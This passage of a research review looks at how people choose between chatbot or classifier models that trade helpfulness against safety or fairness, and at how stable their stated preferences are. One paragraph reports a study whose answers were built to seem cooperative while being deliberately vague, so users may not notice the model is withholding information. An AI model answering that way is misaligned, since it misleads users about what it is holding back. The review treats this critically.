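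Some of this variety may reflect confusion rather than different values, given how many questions about trade-offs participants got wrong. Yu and colleagues don't report whether people who understood the trade-offs chose differently from people who didn't. Participants still rated the interfaces about 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7 for helping them find a model that matched their values.

After using the interface, 22.3 percent of people trusted the predictions more and 25.1 percent trusted them less. In the group without an interface, trust changed for 30 percent just from answering the questions, so the interface probably accounts for less than half of the changes. Some people gained trust because they now understood how the program worked. One lost trust on seeing that the settings could produce almost any result the researchers wanted. People also disagreed about whether an accuracy of around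 70 percent was good. Developers can't count on reassuring people by publishing a range of models, although a fall in trust may be healthy if people had trusted the system without knowing its error rate.

Yu and colleagues also interviewed six experts with backgrounds in criminal law, justice, public policy and statistics. All six learned the interface quickly and answered the comprehension questions correctly. They thought the interface made the trade-offs clear, but one pointed out that it can't settle the moral question of where to draw the line. Another saw it more as a way to teach the public than as a tool for policymakers to use in a meeting. The researchers began recruiting at a conference on fairness in machine learning, so the experts were likely to be interested in such a tool.

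One expert expected stakeholders to state exchange rates, such as a false positive being three times as bad as a false negative. That is enough to choose a threshold. If c is the cost of each kind of mistake and p is a defendant's probability of reoffending, predicting a new offence has the lower expected cost when

p > c(false positive) / (c(false positive) + c(false negative)).

If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold is 0.5 when the two kinds of error are equally bad and 0.75 when the ratio is three to one. Someone who gave the three-to-one ratio but set the slider to 0.5 would have contradicted themselves. The experiment didn't compare stated ratios with chosen thresholds, though this would be a useful check.

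Each participant chose only once, so we don't know whether the same people would have picked the same models on another day. Testing this would require studies that repeat the choice.

### Choosing between two flawed models

Showing people just two models makes the task easier. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 people which of two models a city should use to decide who gets bail. Each model treated Black and White defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. The clearest preference came from this pair:

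| | Equal false positives | Equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 79% for one group, 53% for the other | 61% for both |
| Defendants wrongly denied bail | 35% for both | 45% for one group, 24% for the other |

When White defendants were worse off, 53.7 percent preferred the model with equal false positives and 14.6 percent the one with equal accuracy. When Black defendants were worse off, the figures were 56.8 and 18.2 percent. The rest were unsure.

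Harrison and colleagues conclude that people care more about equal false positives than about equal accuracy. But if the groups are the same size, the model with equal false positives is also right more often on average, 66 percent of the time compared with 61 percent for the other model, and the average rate of wrongful denial is almost the same for both. A participant who ignored race and wanted the more accurate model would therefore have made the popular choice.

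The other pairs mostly divided people. In nine of the twelve versions of the task, neither model had a significant lead, and at least 24.4 percent of participants preferred each model. Harrison and colleagues warn that a developer who settles such a question by a bare majority will leave many people unhappy.

They also asked whether people would rather have a human judge than either model. In eight of the twelve versions, people significantly preferred the judge, by majorities of 58.3 to 80.5 percent. The most common reason was that a judge can consider each case individually. If participants could have chosen only between models, the study would have missed this objection, and their choices could have looked like approval. Developers who ask people to choose from a set of models should therefore let them reject the whole set. One of Yu and colleagues' experts likewise thought the interface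 could help people decide whether a model was fit to deploy at all.

Preferences also depend on what the system is for. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave each of 777 people in the United States one of four scenarios. Each trade-off had four options, ranging from fully protecting one objective to fully protecting the other. The privacy risk was that an employee could work out how many women were in the training data, and the security risk was that someone could tamper with the system to get false results.

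| Scenario | Accuracy over fairness | Fairness over privacy | Security over fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| Hiring | 68% | 67% | 49% |
| Mortgages | 75% | 43% | 67% |
| Health insurance | 78% | 44% | 55% |

Most people put fairness ahead of privacy for sentencing and hiring, but not for mortgages or insurance. This difference between uses supports the objection that a knee rule picks the same model for a children's tutor as for a research tool.

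The large majorities for accuracy contrast with Yu and colleagues' results, where slightly more people chose the least disparity than the fewest errors. The two studies described the choice differently. Bosri and colleagues used hair colour as the example of bias, with options that favoured brunettes to different degrees, and the completely unbiased option gave a "highly incorrect" result. Yu and colleagues let people reduce disparities of race or gender, and for race the least unequal model made 32 percent more errors than the most accurate one. People may find favouring brunettes less serious than favouring White defendants, and may think "highly incorrect" sounds worse than 32 percent more errors. We can't infer from these studies how much the average person values fairness, because that depends on the kind of unfairness and how much accuracy is lost by reducing it.

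Bosri and colleagues also removed a neutral option after a pilot study. This forced people to lean one way, so the results don't show how many had no preference.

### How the display changes the choice

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, tested the effect of presentation in three experiments with more than 1,500 people in total. Participants chose one of two models to invest money with. One gave men and women the same return, and the other gave a higher average return but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50 percent to everyone, and the biased one 40 percent to men and 80 percent to women.

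In the main experiment, 1,326 people each made 48 choices. People who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.8 percent for those who saw the same returns as bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers encourage people to work out the difference between men's and women's returns, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Participants who said they compared the differences chose the fair model more often, which is consistent with this explanation.

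In a second experiment, which used only two levels of bias but tried eight wordings and four chart styles, people chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7 percent) than with text (41.0 percent). Gaba and colleagues reasonably reply that two levels of bias can't be compared with the full range in the first experiment, but this also means that the advantage of text isn't a general rule. The small reversal may be noise. The researchers call it significant, but they treated thousands of resampled copies of the data as separate observations, which makes small differences look much more certain than they are.

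Labels affected people's choices more than switching between charts and text had in the second experiment. In the third, with 209 people, some of the charts carried a warning that one model was unfair to a specific gender. Without a warning, people chose the fair model 38.0 percent of the time. A warning on the biased model raised this to 54.2 percent, and a false warning on the fair model lowered it to 25.4 percent, even though the chart still showed equal returns. If a developer marked model C "recommended" or model A "less safe", the label might well outweigh the scores.

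The main experiment also varied whether people invested for themselves or for a client whose gender they didn't know. The table gives the share who chose the fair model.

| | Biased model favours participant's gender | Biased model favours the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Investing for themselves | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Investing for a client | 38.3% | 50.1% |

People were much more tolerant of bias when they gained from it. Choosing for a client reduced the gap between the two columns from 37 points to 12 but had little effect on the overall average. The participants had no real money at stake, so self-interest might matter even more in practice.

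Someone who picks a chatbot for their own use gets all of model A's extra helpfulness, while other people bear most of the risk from the harmful requests it mishandles. The same person might pick C or E if asked to choose for everyone. Before asking people to choose, a developer should tell them whether they are choosing for themselves or for everyone.

*Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a project at the Wharton School, is about whether the way researchers ask people to choose can affect what those people think is fair. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues describe an interactive tool in which people set risk thresholds and watch several measures of fairness change. This would test the procedure's influence more directly than the earlier studies do, but the Mack Institute at Wharton lists the project as a funded research proposal, and the team doesn't seem to have published any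 results.

The way options are displayed may affect which one people pick. In a study by Harrison and colleagues, participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal rates of bail, at least when White defendants were worse off. In a 2019 study by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, people preferred equal rates of favourable decisions. Harrison and colleagues think the different displays may explain the disagreement, but the studies differed in other ways too.

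### More than two objectives

None of these experiments measured how many objectives a person can weigh at once. The researchers mostly avoided the problem by showing two at a time. Harrison and colleagues left out more complicated definitions of fairness because they are hard to explain briefly. Hsiao and colleagues reduced the decision to setting thresholds. People struggled with questions about two objectives even with an interface, so they seem unlikely to handle five well without a lot of help.

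Showing five objectives in pairs takes 10 pairs, and showing seven takes 21. A person's answers to different pairs may also be inconsistent. The order of the choices can matter too. In Yu and colleagues' interface, the curve of errors against disparity depended on the threshold, so someone who set the threshold first limited what they could choose next.

Asking about each objective separately is easier, but people tend to say that everything matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public data set in which people rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factual accuracy 88.7, fluency 86.8 and safety 80.5. Of the 1,396 participants, 33 gave all seven qualities the same rating. These ratings are weak evidence of what people would give up.

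Software can reduce the burden by discarding dominated models. *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2023) describes Fairkit-learn, a tool that can handle more than 70 definitions of fairness but plots one measure of fairness against one of quality. In one example, it trained about 80 models on the recidivism data and found that only seven were on the Pareto front. The user could then see that accepting a drop in accuracy from 68 to 63 percent would raise the fairness score from 45 to 69 percent.

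In a study of fairkit-learn, 54 students of data science and software engineering used it and two existing toolkits. With fairkit-learn, they produced models that balanced fairness and accuracy better than with either of the others. IBM's AI Fairness 360, one of the other two, may still be better for someone who wants only fairness. Much of fairkit-learn's advantage could come from its automatic search through combinations of settings, which neither of the other toolkits offers. The study therefore supports giving people a good set of models to choose from, but provides less evidence about whether the charts helped them choose.

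Johnson and colleagues also report that informed users sometimes made poor decisions and didn't select the fairest models. But a student might have passed over the fairest model because they thought it sacrificed too much accuracy. That choice is clearly a mistake only if the chosen model is dominated or the student was trying to get the fairest one.

People may also want objectives that the developer hasn't measured. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without expertise in AI to decide how to judge the fairness of a credit-rating system. The participants wanted to protect many more characteristics than the law does, set stricter limits than experts usually do, and sometimes preferred to design their own measures of fairness. A chart of two scores can't accommodate these preferences because it only compares models on measures the developer has already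 chosen.

### From classifiers to chatbots

No published study seems to have given people a family of chat models that range from helpful to cautious, shown them the scores and asked them to pick one. The closest evidence comes from people judging individual answers, or comparing two models that differ in more than how they balance helpfulness and caution.

Yuan and colleagues asked human reviewers to weigh safety and helpfulness together when comparing OpenAI's newer safety training with its older approach, which taught models to refuse. The reviewers preferred the models with the newer training and also rated them safer and more helpful. In the controlled comparison, the safety scores were 0.90 for the newer training and 0.87 for the older. Because the newer models were better on both measures, they would be the better choice however people weighed the two, so the result doesn't show how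 much helpfulness people would give up for safety.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge answers to requests that could be innocent or harmful. The researchers assigned each participant a motive for asking. A request for classic jokes, for example, might be for a light-hearted book or for material to offend people with. Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. The ratings did not include the views of people the answers might harm. A developer who averaged ratings like these to choose among the seven models would probably end up with A, the least safe.

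Among the answers that held something back, participants preferred general information without usable details, which drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. In the recidivism study, counts of correct and incorrect predictions described most of what mattered about a model. A chatbot's safety score doesn't show how it declines, so two models could handle the same percentage of harmful requests safely and still feel very different to use. The preferred style also has a drawback that neither score would measure. Zheng and colleagues wrote these answers to seem cooperative while being deliberately vague, so a user may not realise that the model is withholding something.

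People's stated priorities are also a weak guide to how they rate answers. In the data that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed, participants stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 chatbots. People who prioritised a quality favoured answers from models that others considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on an automatic measure of it. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't ask about, were at least as closely related to the ratings as the automatic measures were. Those measures were simple calculations from the text, so more sophisticated graders might do better. Still, someone who chooses a model for its high safety score may not get what they mean by "safe".

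Trying a chatbot also gives people a misleading sample of the trade-off. Suppose one in a hundred of a user's requests is potentially harmful, and the user tries C and E for a hundred requests each. On average, C would mishandle 0.16 of the potentially harmful requests and E 0.06, so most people would never see either model mishandle one. The difference in helpfulness could show up in dozens of answers. Trying the models would therefore push people towards C, even if they would have chosen E from a table of scores. But a table makes the difference in helpfulness hard to judge, because few people know what losing 14 points feels like.

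The particular preferences in the classifier studies are unlikely to carry over to chatbots, since people's views on bail are a poor guide to how they want questions about poisons answered. People choosing between chatbots will probably still face the problems of presentation, because the trade-offs are no easier to understand and misleading labels are no easier to ignore. People who disagree this much about bail probably also disagree about what a chatbot should refuse.

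A direct test would now require fairly little compute, because one training run can produce the whole family of models. Researchers could show all participants the scores for C, D and E, and show half the participants sample answers too, including some to harmful requests. They could ask some people to choose for themselves and others to choose for all users, check that everyone understood the scores, and let anyone reject all three models. If the sample answers alone led many people to choose C instead of E, developers would know that a table of scores isn't enough to find out what people want.

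## Whether people's trade-offs stay the same

The studies of people choosing between models asked each person only once. Someone who picks model C on Monday might pick E on Thursday, and a developer who asked only once would miss the change. Psychologists have studied such changes for decades, mostly in choices about gambles, jobs and medical treatment, and they disagree about what causes them.

### Found or constructed

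On one view, a person already has a rate at which they would trade helpfulness for safety, and each question measures it with some error. On the other, the person works out an answer when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that the evidence favours the second view for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a 2006 book with the same title, add that people use any cues available, including misleading ones.

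Their main evidence is that people give different answers to equivalent questions. In a Las Vegas casino, people compared a gamble with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and one with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They chose the two about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price they would accept for each gamble, about 88 percent put a higher price on the second, and so did 87 percent of those who had just chosen the first. Slovic explains this as another case of anchoring, in which people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little.

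Another of Slovic's examples is closer to a developer's problem. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic explains that people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose, because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give.

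Something similar could happen with C and E. Suppose a developer asks how helpful a model with C's 84 percent safety would have to be to be as good as E overall, and the chooser says 74. C scores 76 for helpfulness, so this answer favours C. But the same chooser might pick E when shown the two models side by side, because safety matters most to them. They could give the same two conflicting answers again next week.

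The two views therefore predict different results when a developer repeats a question. If people already have preferences and report them with some error, their answers should scatter around a fixed value, and averaging them should bring the developer closer to it. If people construct their preferences when asked, changing the form of the question should shift their answers in a predictable direction. The same question in the same setting might still get steady answers, largely because of the setting, so steady answers don't prove that a preference existed beforehand. Both views also predict inconsistent answers when people find the options nearly equal, so repeating a question can't by itself show which view is right, though it does show how far to trust a single answer.

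The constructed view has limits. Slovic notes that economists eventually eliminated the reversals with gambles in markets that had repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person choosing an operating point gets none of these unless the developer supplies them. If the procedure helps to shape the answer, the developer should choose that procedure deliberately and be ready to defend it. Slovic cites advice that survey designers should think of themselves as architects building a defensible value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

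### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers measured *response stability*, the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer to a repeated question.

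The two studies had 30 and 82 participants, but the analysis included only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 questions. Answers were about 99 percent stable on pairs where nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, and less stable on pairs that divided people. In one divisive pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependant, but had waited longer and would be able to work more afterwards. Stability on this pair averaged 86 percent. The paper's abstract says that people changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10 to 18 percent of the time, but the averages for individual pairs range from 10 to 14 percent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six repeated pairs.

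Fourteen percent understates the problem for a developer who asks once. It is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, and the developer doesn't know which answer is usual. If someone gives their usual answer with probability s, two separate answers disagree with probability

2s(1 − s).

At a stability of 86 percent, a person asked about the same controversial pair on another day would give a different answer 24 percent of the time. Adjusting for some people being much steadier than others lowers this to about 20 percent.

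Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each detail, then added up the weights for each of the two patients. Answers were less stable when the two totals were closer. Accidental clicks don't explain the instability. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6.

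Close calls reveal the most about how much of one objective people would give up for another, but people answer them less consistently than easy comparisons, which reveal little. This makes the trade-off harder to infer.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. In the second study, the predictions of models from two sessions by the same person matched on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. The researchers find it surprising that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions, while each session model used only about 60 answers. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, predictions from their session models still matched on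 only 89 percent of pairs. The small samples could therefore account for more than half of the apparent disagreement within a person.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, ranging from the easiest, where seven of eight details favoured the same patient, to the hardest, where four favoured each.

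On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often where the details conflicted. Someone who answered six presentations by tossing a coin would do so about 34 percent of the time rather than 50, because one side normally comes up more often than the other. The highest rate among the pairs, 20 percent, is therefore more than half the rate for random answers. The public's rate may be higher, because about two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who did were probably more conscientious.

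Both studies used members of the public with nothing at stake. A safety team that chooses operating points as part of its job might make more consistent trade-offs, but neither study tested this.

### Noise or a change of mind

A person's answers could change because they are tired or because their judgement has improved, and a developer should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second. Keswani and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by fitting a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then split people at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how closely the models from successive sessions matched.

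| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from successive sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Similar | 147 | Relied more on their most important detail |
| Stable | Different | 49 | Relied more on their most important detail |
| Unstable | Similar | 55 | Little change |
| Unstable | Different | 153 | Weights on the details moved a lot |

Each pattern has at least two explanations. People who came to rely on one detail may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. Their early answers are more trustworthy in the first case, and their later answers in the second. People who kept using many details inconsistently may have had no settled view or preferred to think about each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't fully distinguish between these explanations, and that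 researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

The evidence that the last group's trade-offs changed is weaker than it looks. The measure of how far the weights moved adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only rise. With 60 answers per session, random answers alone would also make the fitted weights shift from session to session. Many of these 153 people may have answered inconsistently without changing their trade-offs.

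The researchers then tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the last group in the table than for the first. The gap was largest for a neural network trained separately on each person's answers and smallest for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict choices people make almost at random.

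More tellingly, errors for the last group grew with time. Networks trained on the first, third or fourth session did steadily worse on later questions, though the trend for the second session narrowly missed significance. Constant noise would produce a constant error rate, so something was changing. It could have been people's values or their attention, since answers also become harder to predict as people get more careless.

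Asking a third time is a better way to separate noise from a change of mind. After a reversal, the third answer should match the second if the person has changed their mind, but is equally likely to match either earlier answer if the answers vary only at random. If it matches the second in well over half of reversals, a developer can conclude that some of them were real changes of mind.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used three rounds to test whether people's moral judgements stay the same. They asked people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, for example by diverting a shark towards a lone swimmer. The 288 participants rated six such dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On average, 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should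 not". The share was lowest, at 8 percent, for a surgeon killing a patient for their organs, and highest, at 20 percent, for redirecting poisonous gas. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgements.

After another week, 241 of them answered again. People who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes mostly didn't last. Few of the changes seem to have come from reflection. Only 16 percent of people said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

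That conclusion may go a little too far. The researchers report the odds of a further change, not the share of people who went back to their first answer. Those odds and the overall rate of reversals suggest that roughly a third of the first reversals were followed by another, whereas pure noise would give nearly half. This estimate is rough, but a minority of the changes may have been real.

### Choosing can move the weights

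Making a decision can also change what people say matters to them. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of possible jobs, such as the salary and the length of the commute. The students then chose between two job offers, one with better pay and holidays and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. When they rated the features again right after choosing, their ratings had shifted to support the choice. They rated the good features of the chosen job as better than before and its bad features as less bad.

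A week later, these ratings had returned to roughly where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, this took no more than 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions.

The results are less clear for the importance of each feature, which is closer to a weight. On a scale from 0 to 8, students in the first experiment initially gave an average importance of 5.7 to the features on which their chosen job was worse. This fell to 4.6 when they chose and was still only 4.8 a week later. With so few students, the failure to recover might be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that choosing leaves the weights unchanged.

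Judging by the experiment, someone who has just picked C will probably play down the safety they gave up, so their stated weights will seem to confirm C. A developer who wants to use the weights to check a choice should ask for them before the choice is made, or at least some days after it.

Practice can make people's answers steadier. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had 84 students choose between unpleasant noises, which they had no experience of doing. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points a student earned towards their pay for listening. One group first read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one noise was plainly the worse deal, and a fourth made hard choices with real trade-offs. All four groups then compared 45 new pairs. Preferences settled fastest in the fourth group,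 and two further studies found that making choices, and repeating them, also helped.

Hoeffler and Ariely take a middle position. They argue that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. If so, a developer should start with a few practice comparisons that involve a real conflict, such as B against C or E against F, and discard the answers. But practice could make people consistent without making them right. Someone who happened to favour safety at first might learn to keep favouring it.

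### Retests in medicine

Health researchers often ask patients to choose between treatments that differ in several ways, then infer from the choices how much weight patients give each difference. This is much like inferring a trade-off from comparisons of model outputs. A few of the health studies have asked the same people twice.

*Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* reports a retest of patients' preferences after three months. The two sets of results agreed with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.37. Strong priorities were more stable. Among patients who gave pain relief at least half of the total weight in the first test, 88 percent ranked it first or second in the retest. Patients may have learned something from three months of treatment, so the low figures may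 reflect real changes in preference as well as noise.

In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, participants made the same choice only 57.9 percent of the time when a question was repeated. They could pick either of two options or neither, but they picked neither so rarely that even unrelated answers would have matched at least 45 percent of the time.

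The stability of people's answers depends heavily on the form of the question. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* describes a retest in which 47 of 48 people gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether they would want a test. Nearly everybody in the main survey wanted the tests, so this was an easy question, like the kidney pairs with 99 percent stability. The result doesn't show that yes-or-no questions are reliable in general. The prices people named are closer to an exchange rate, and they were much less stable. Only 14 of the 42 people who named a valid price both times named the same one, and 25 of 43 chose the same price band.

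Some trade-offs hold steady. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* found that people's willingness to wait for a larger sum of money changed little over a month, but their scores were poor predictors of the behaviour they were supposed to explain. The researchers also suspect that answers were especially consistent on one immediate retest because people remembered their earlier ones. Consistent answers can therefore reflect memory, and even a stable preference score may not help a developer predict what the person will want in practice.

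Radiotherapy planning is the nearest thing in medicine to choosing from a Pareto front. The planner wants a high dose in the tumour and a low dose in the organs around it. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* describes a commercial system that optimises several weighted sums of the objectives, producing at least n + 1 plans for n objectives and by default up to about 4n. The planner then sees one slider for each objective. Moving a slider improves that objective, and the software immediately shows the new dose by blending the stored plans.

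*Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* notes that the quality of manually produced plans can vary significantly with the planner's expertise. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had novices use a Pareto system to plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Two experienced oncologists rated the plans without knowing how they were made, and the study reached the conclusion stated in its title. But two planners can both produce a good plan while making quite different trade-offs, and studies of this kind are designed to compare quality. They don't show whether a planner who returned to the same Pareto front a week later would choose the same point.

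In one radiotherapy method, people choose their trade-offs only once. In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, two institutions each explored the trade-offs on 10 past prostate patients, and software then applied their preferred balance to 20 others. This removes day-to-day variation between plans, but if the planners were unusually cautious during those first 10 cases, every later patient gets a cautious plan. A developer who sets one operating point for millions of users runs the same risk.

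### Two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the longest retest with chatbots. In 2023, 1,500 people had described how they wanted AI to behave and rated answers from 21 language models. In 2025, the researchers brought back 530 of them and showed them their old descriptions, and 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. This is encouraging, but agreeing with one's own words is easier than writing the same thing again. Nearly half also edited their descriptions, mostly in small ways.

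People can also keep endorsing the same broad statement while the trade-off they want changes. Someone could endorse "be helpful but don't cause harm" on both occasions but want C the first time and E the second.

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether a model fitted to a person's old ratings still suited them. Each participant talked to four unnamed models. The first was trained on everyone's 2023 ratings and used settings learned from the participant's own. The second was trained on the pooled ratings alone. The third was an ordinary Llama model, and the fourth received a written description of the participant. After the first answers, participants picked their favourite.

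| Model | Picked as favourite |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the participant's own old ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's old ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Both models trained on the old ratings beat the ordinary one, so the ratings were still useful. But most of the benefit came from what people had in common. After full conversations, people rated the individually fitted model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Their individual tastes may have changed in two years, or the original ratings may never have revealed much about those tastes. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to fit another model to new ratings from the same people.

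Participants' answers in the experiment also differed within a few minutes. They both ranked the four models and rated each from 0 to 100. The two methods put the same model on top in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance. So in nearly a third of cases, the favourite depended on how the researchers asked, though some of these may have been near-ties.

PRISM-X didn't offer a range of models from helpful to cautious. Its participants also tended to reward longer answers, and length may have affected their judgments more than any difference in values. No study seems to have retested people on a set of language models that balance objectives differently. Researchers who ran a first experiment with C, D and E could do so by inviting the same people back one and two weeks later.

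### What instability costs

How much instability matters depends on where the chooser's exchange rate lies. If k varies between 1 and 3 from day to day, the weighted sum selects C every time, so the inconsistency has no effect. If k varies only between 0.6 and 0.8, the selection switches between C and E, which tie at k = 0.71 and differ by 14 points of helpfulness and 10 points of safety.

By the chooser's own standards, such a mistake costs little. The difference between C's total and E's, in points of safety, is

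(84 + 76k) − (94 + 62k) = 14k − 10.

At k = 0.6, E is ahead by 1.6 points, and at k = 0.8, C is ahead by 1.2 points. Someone who picks the wrong model loses the equivalent of a point or two of safety, which is about the standard error of a safety test with 1,000 prompts.

Other people have more at stake than the person choosing the model. Choosing C over E raises the share of harmful requests that the model mishandles from 6 to 16 percent, but choosing E gives every user a less helpful model. Boerstler and colleagues make the same point about kidney allocation, where a decision-maker may be indifferent about which of two patients gets a kidney, but the patients are not.

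A lasting change of mind matters much more to the chooser than noise around a tie. Suppose the chooser's k was 0.5 when the developer asked, so the developer deployed E, but k has since risen to 2. C is now better than E by 18 points. A developer should therefore ask again after a few months, even if the first answers were perfectly consistent.

The seven models also differ in how far a person's exchange rate can shift before it selects another model. Someone in the middle of C's range could double or halve their rate and still get C. In the middle of E's narrower range, a change by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction is enough to select another model. Choices based on minimum standards can be even more sensitive. Raising the minimum for safety from 84 to 88 percent moves the choice from C past D to E, and few people could be sure of giving the same minimum twice to within 4 points.

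This suggests a check that takes little of the chooser's time.

1. As with swing weights, ask nothing more if the estimated exchange rate is far from any value at which the selected model changes. A factor of two seems a reasonable margin, though nobody has measured how much people's exchange rates for chatbots vary.
2. Otherwise, show the chooser the two models on either side of the switching value. Repeat this on several days, changing the order and mixing in other questions.
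3. Ask at least once in a different form, for example by having the chooser fill in the helpfulness score that would make the two models equally good.

The second step deals with noise, and the third deals with answers that change with how the question is asked. If the chooser prefers E in a direct choice but C when filling in a number, repeating only one form of the question, however often, wouldn't reveal the difference.

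Asking a few times is enough for people whose answers are moderately stable. If someone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time and their errors on different days are independent, a single answer differs from their usual one 14 percent of the time. The majority of three answers is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 2 percent of the time. For someone who gives their usual answer 60 percent of the time, the majority of five is still wrong 32 percent of the time. It isn't worth asking that person 50 times, because the two models are nearly tied for them.

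When a person's answers stay split between C and E, the developer should record a tie instead of treating the last answer as the person's preference. The developer should also show them D, because some people may waver between C and E when they want something in between. At a weight of 0.71, where the preferred model switches between C and E, a weighted sum puts D only 1.3 points of safety behind both. If the person picks D on several different days, that is better evidence of what they want than a weight that keeps crossing 0.71.

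## Who decides, and how one model is settled on for many people

Even if everyone's preferences stayed steady, people would still disagree, as the split choices in Yu and colleagues' study of crime predictors suggest. Osika and colleagues point out that the chooser may be one person with a mandate to decide, a committee of stakeholders or a political body such as a city council. With an adjustable chatbot, each user may also choose. A developer therefore has to decide whose preferences count, and what to do when they conflict.

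### One setting, many settings or a limited range

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pick one operating point for everyone. The developer then has only one model to test, is clearly responsible for the result, and can take account of harm to people who never use the chatbot. But no single model suits everybody. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default can't capture every preference.

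If each user picks their own model instead, nobody has to compromise. Suppose nine people choose from the seven-model example, and four favour B, one favours C and four favour F. If each gets their favourite, the average safety rate across the nine is 85.3 percent, slightly higher than the 84 percent if everyone used C.

That average is misleading because it assumes all nine people send the same number of harmful requests. Someone who wants to do harm will pick A, which mishandles 40 percent of such requests, and the victims have no say in that person's settings. Even well-meaning users may give too little weight to other people. In Gaba and colleagues' experiment, people accepted far more bias when it favoured them.

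The developer can also let users choose within limits. If it offers only C to G, the four people who favour B have to use C, which is 3 points less helpful, and someone with bad intentions can't get a model that is less than 84 percent safe. This seems best in most cases, because users can decide what mainly affects them while the developer limits the risk to others. But the developer still has to choose the limit, and people will disagree about that too. It also has to choose a default, which matters a lot if most users never change it.

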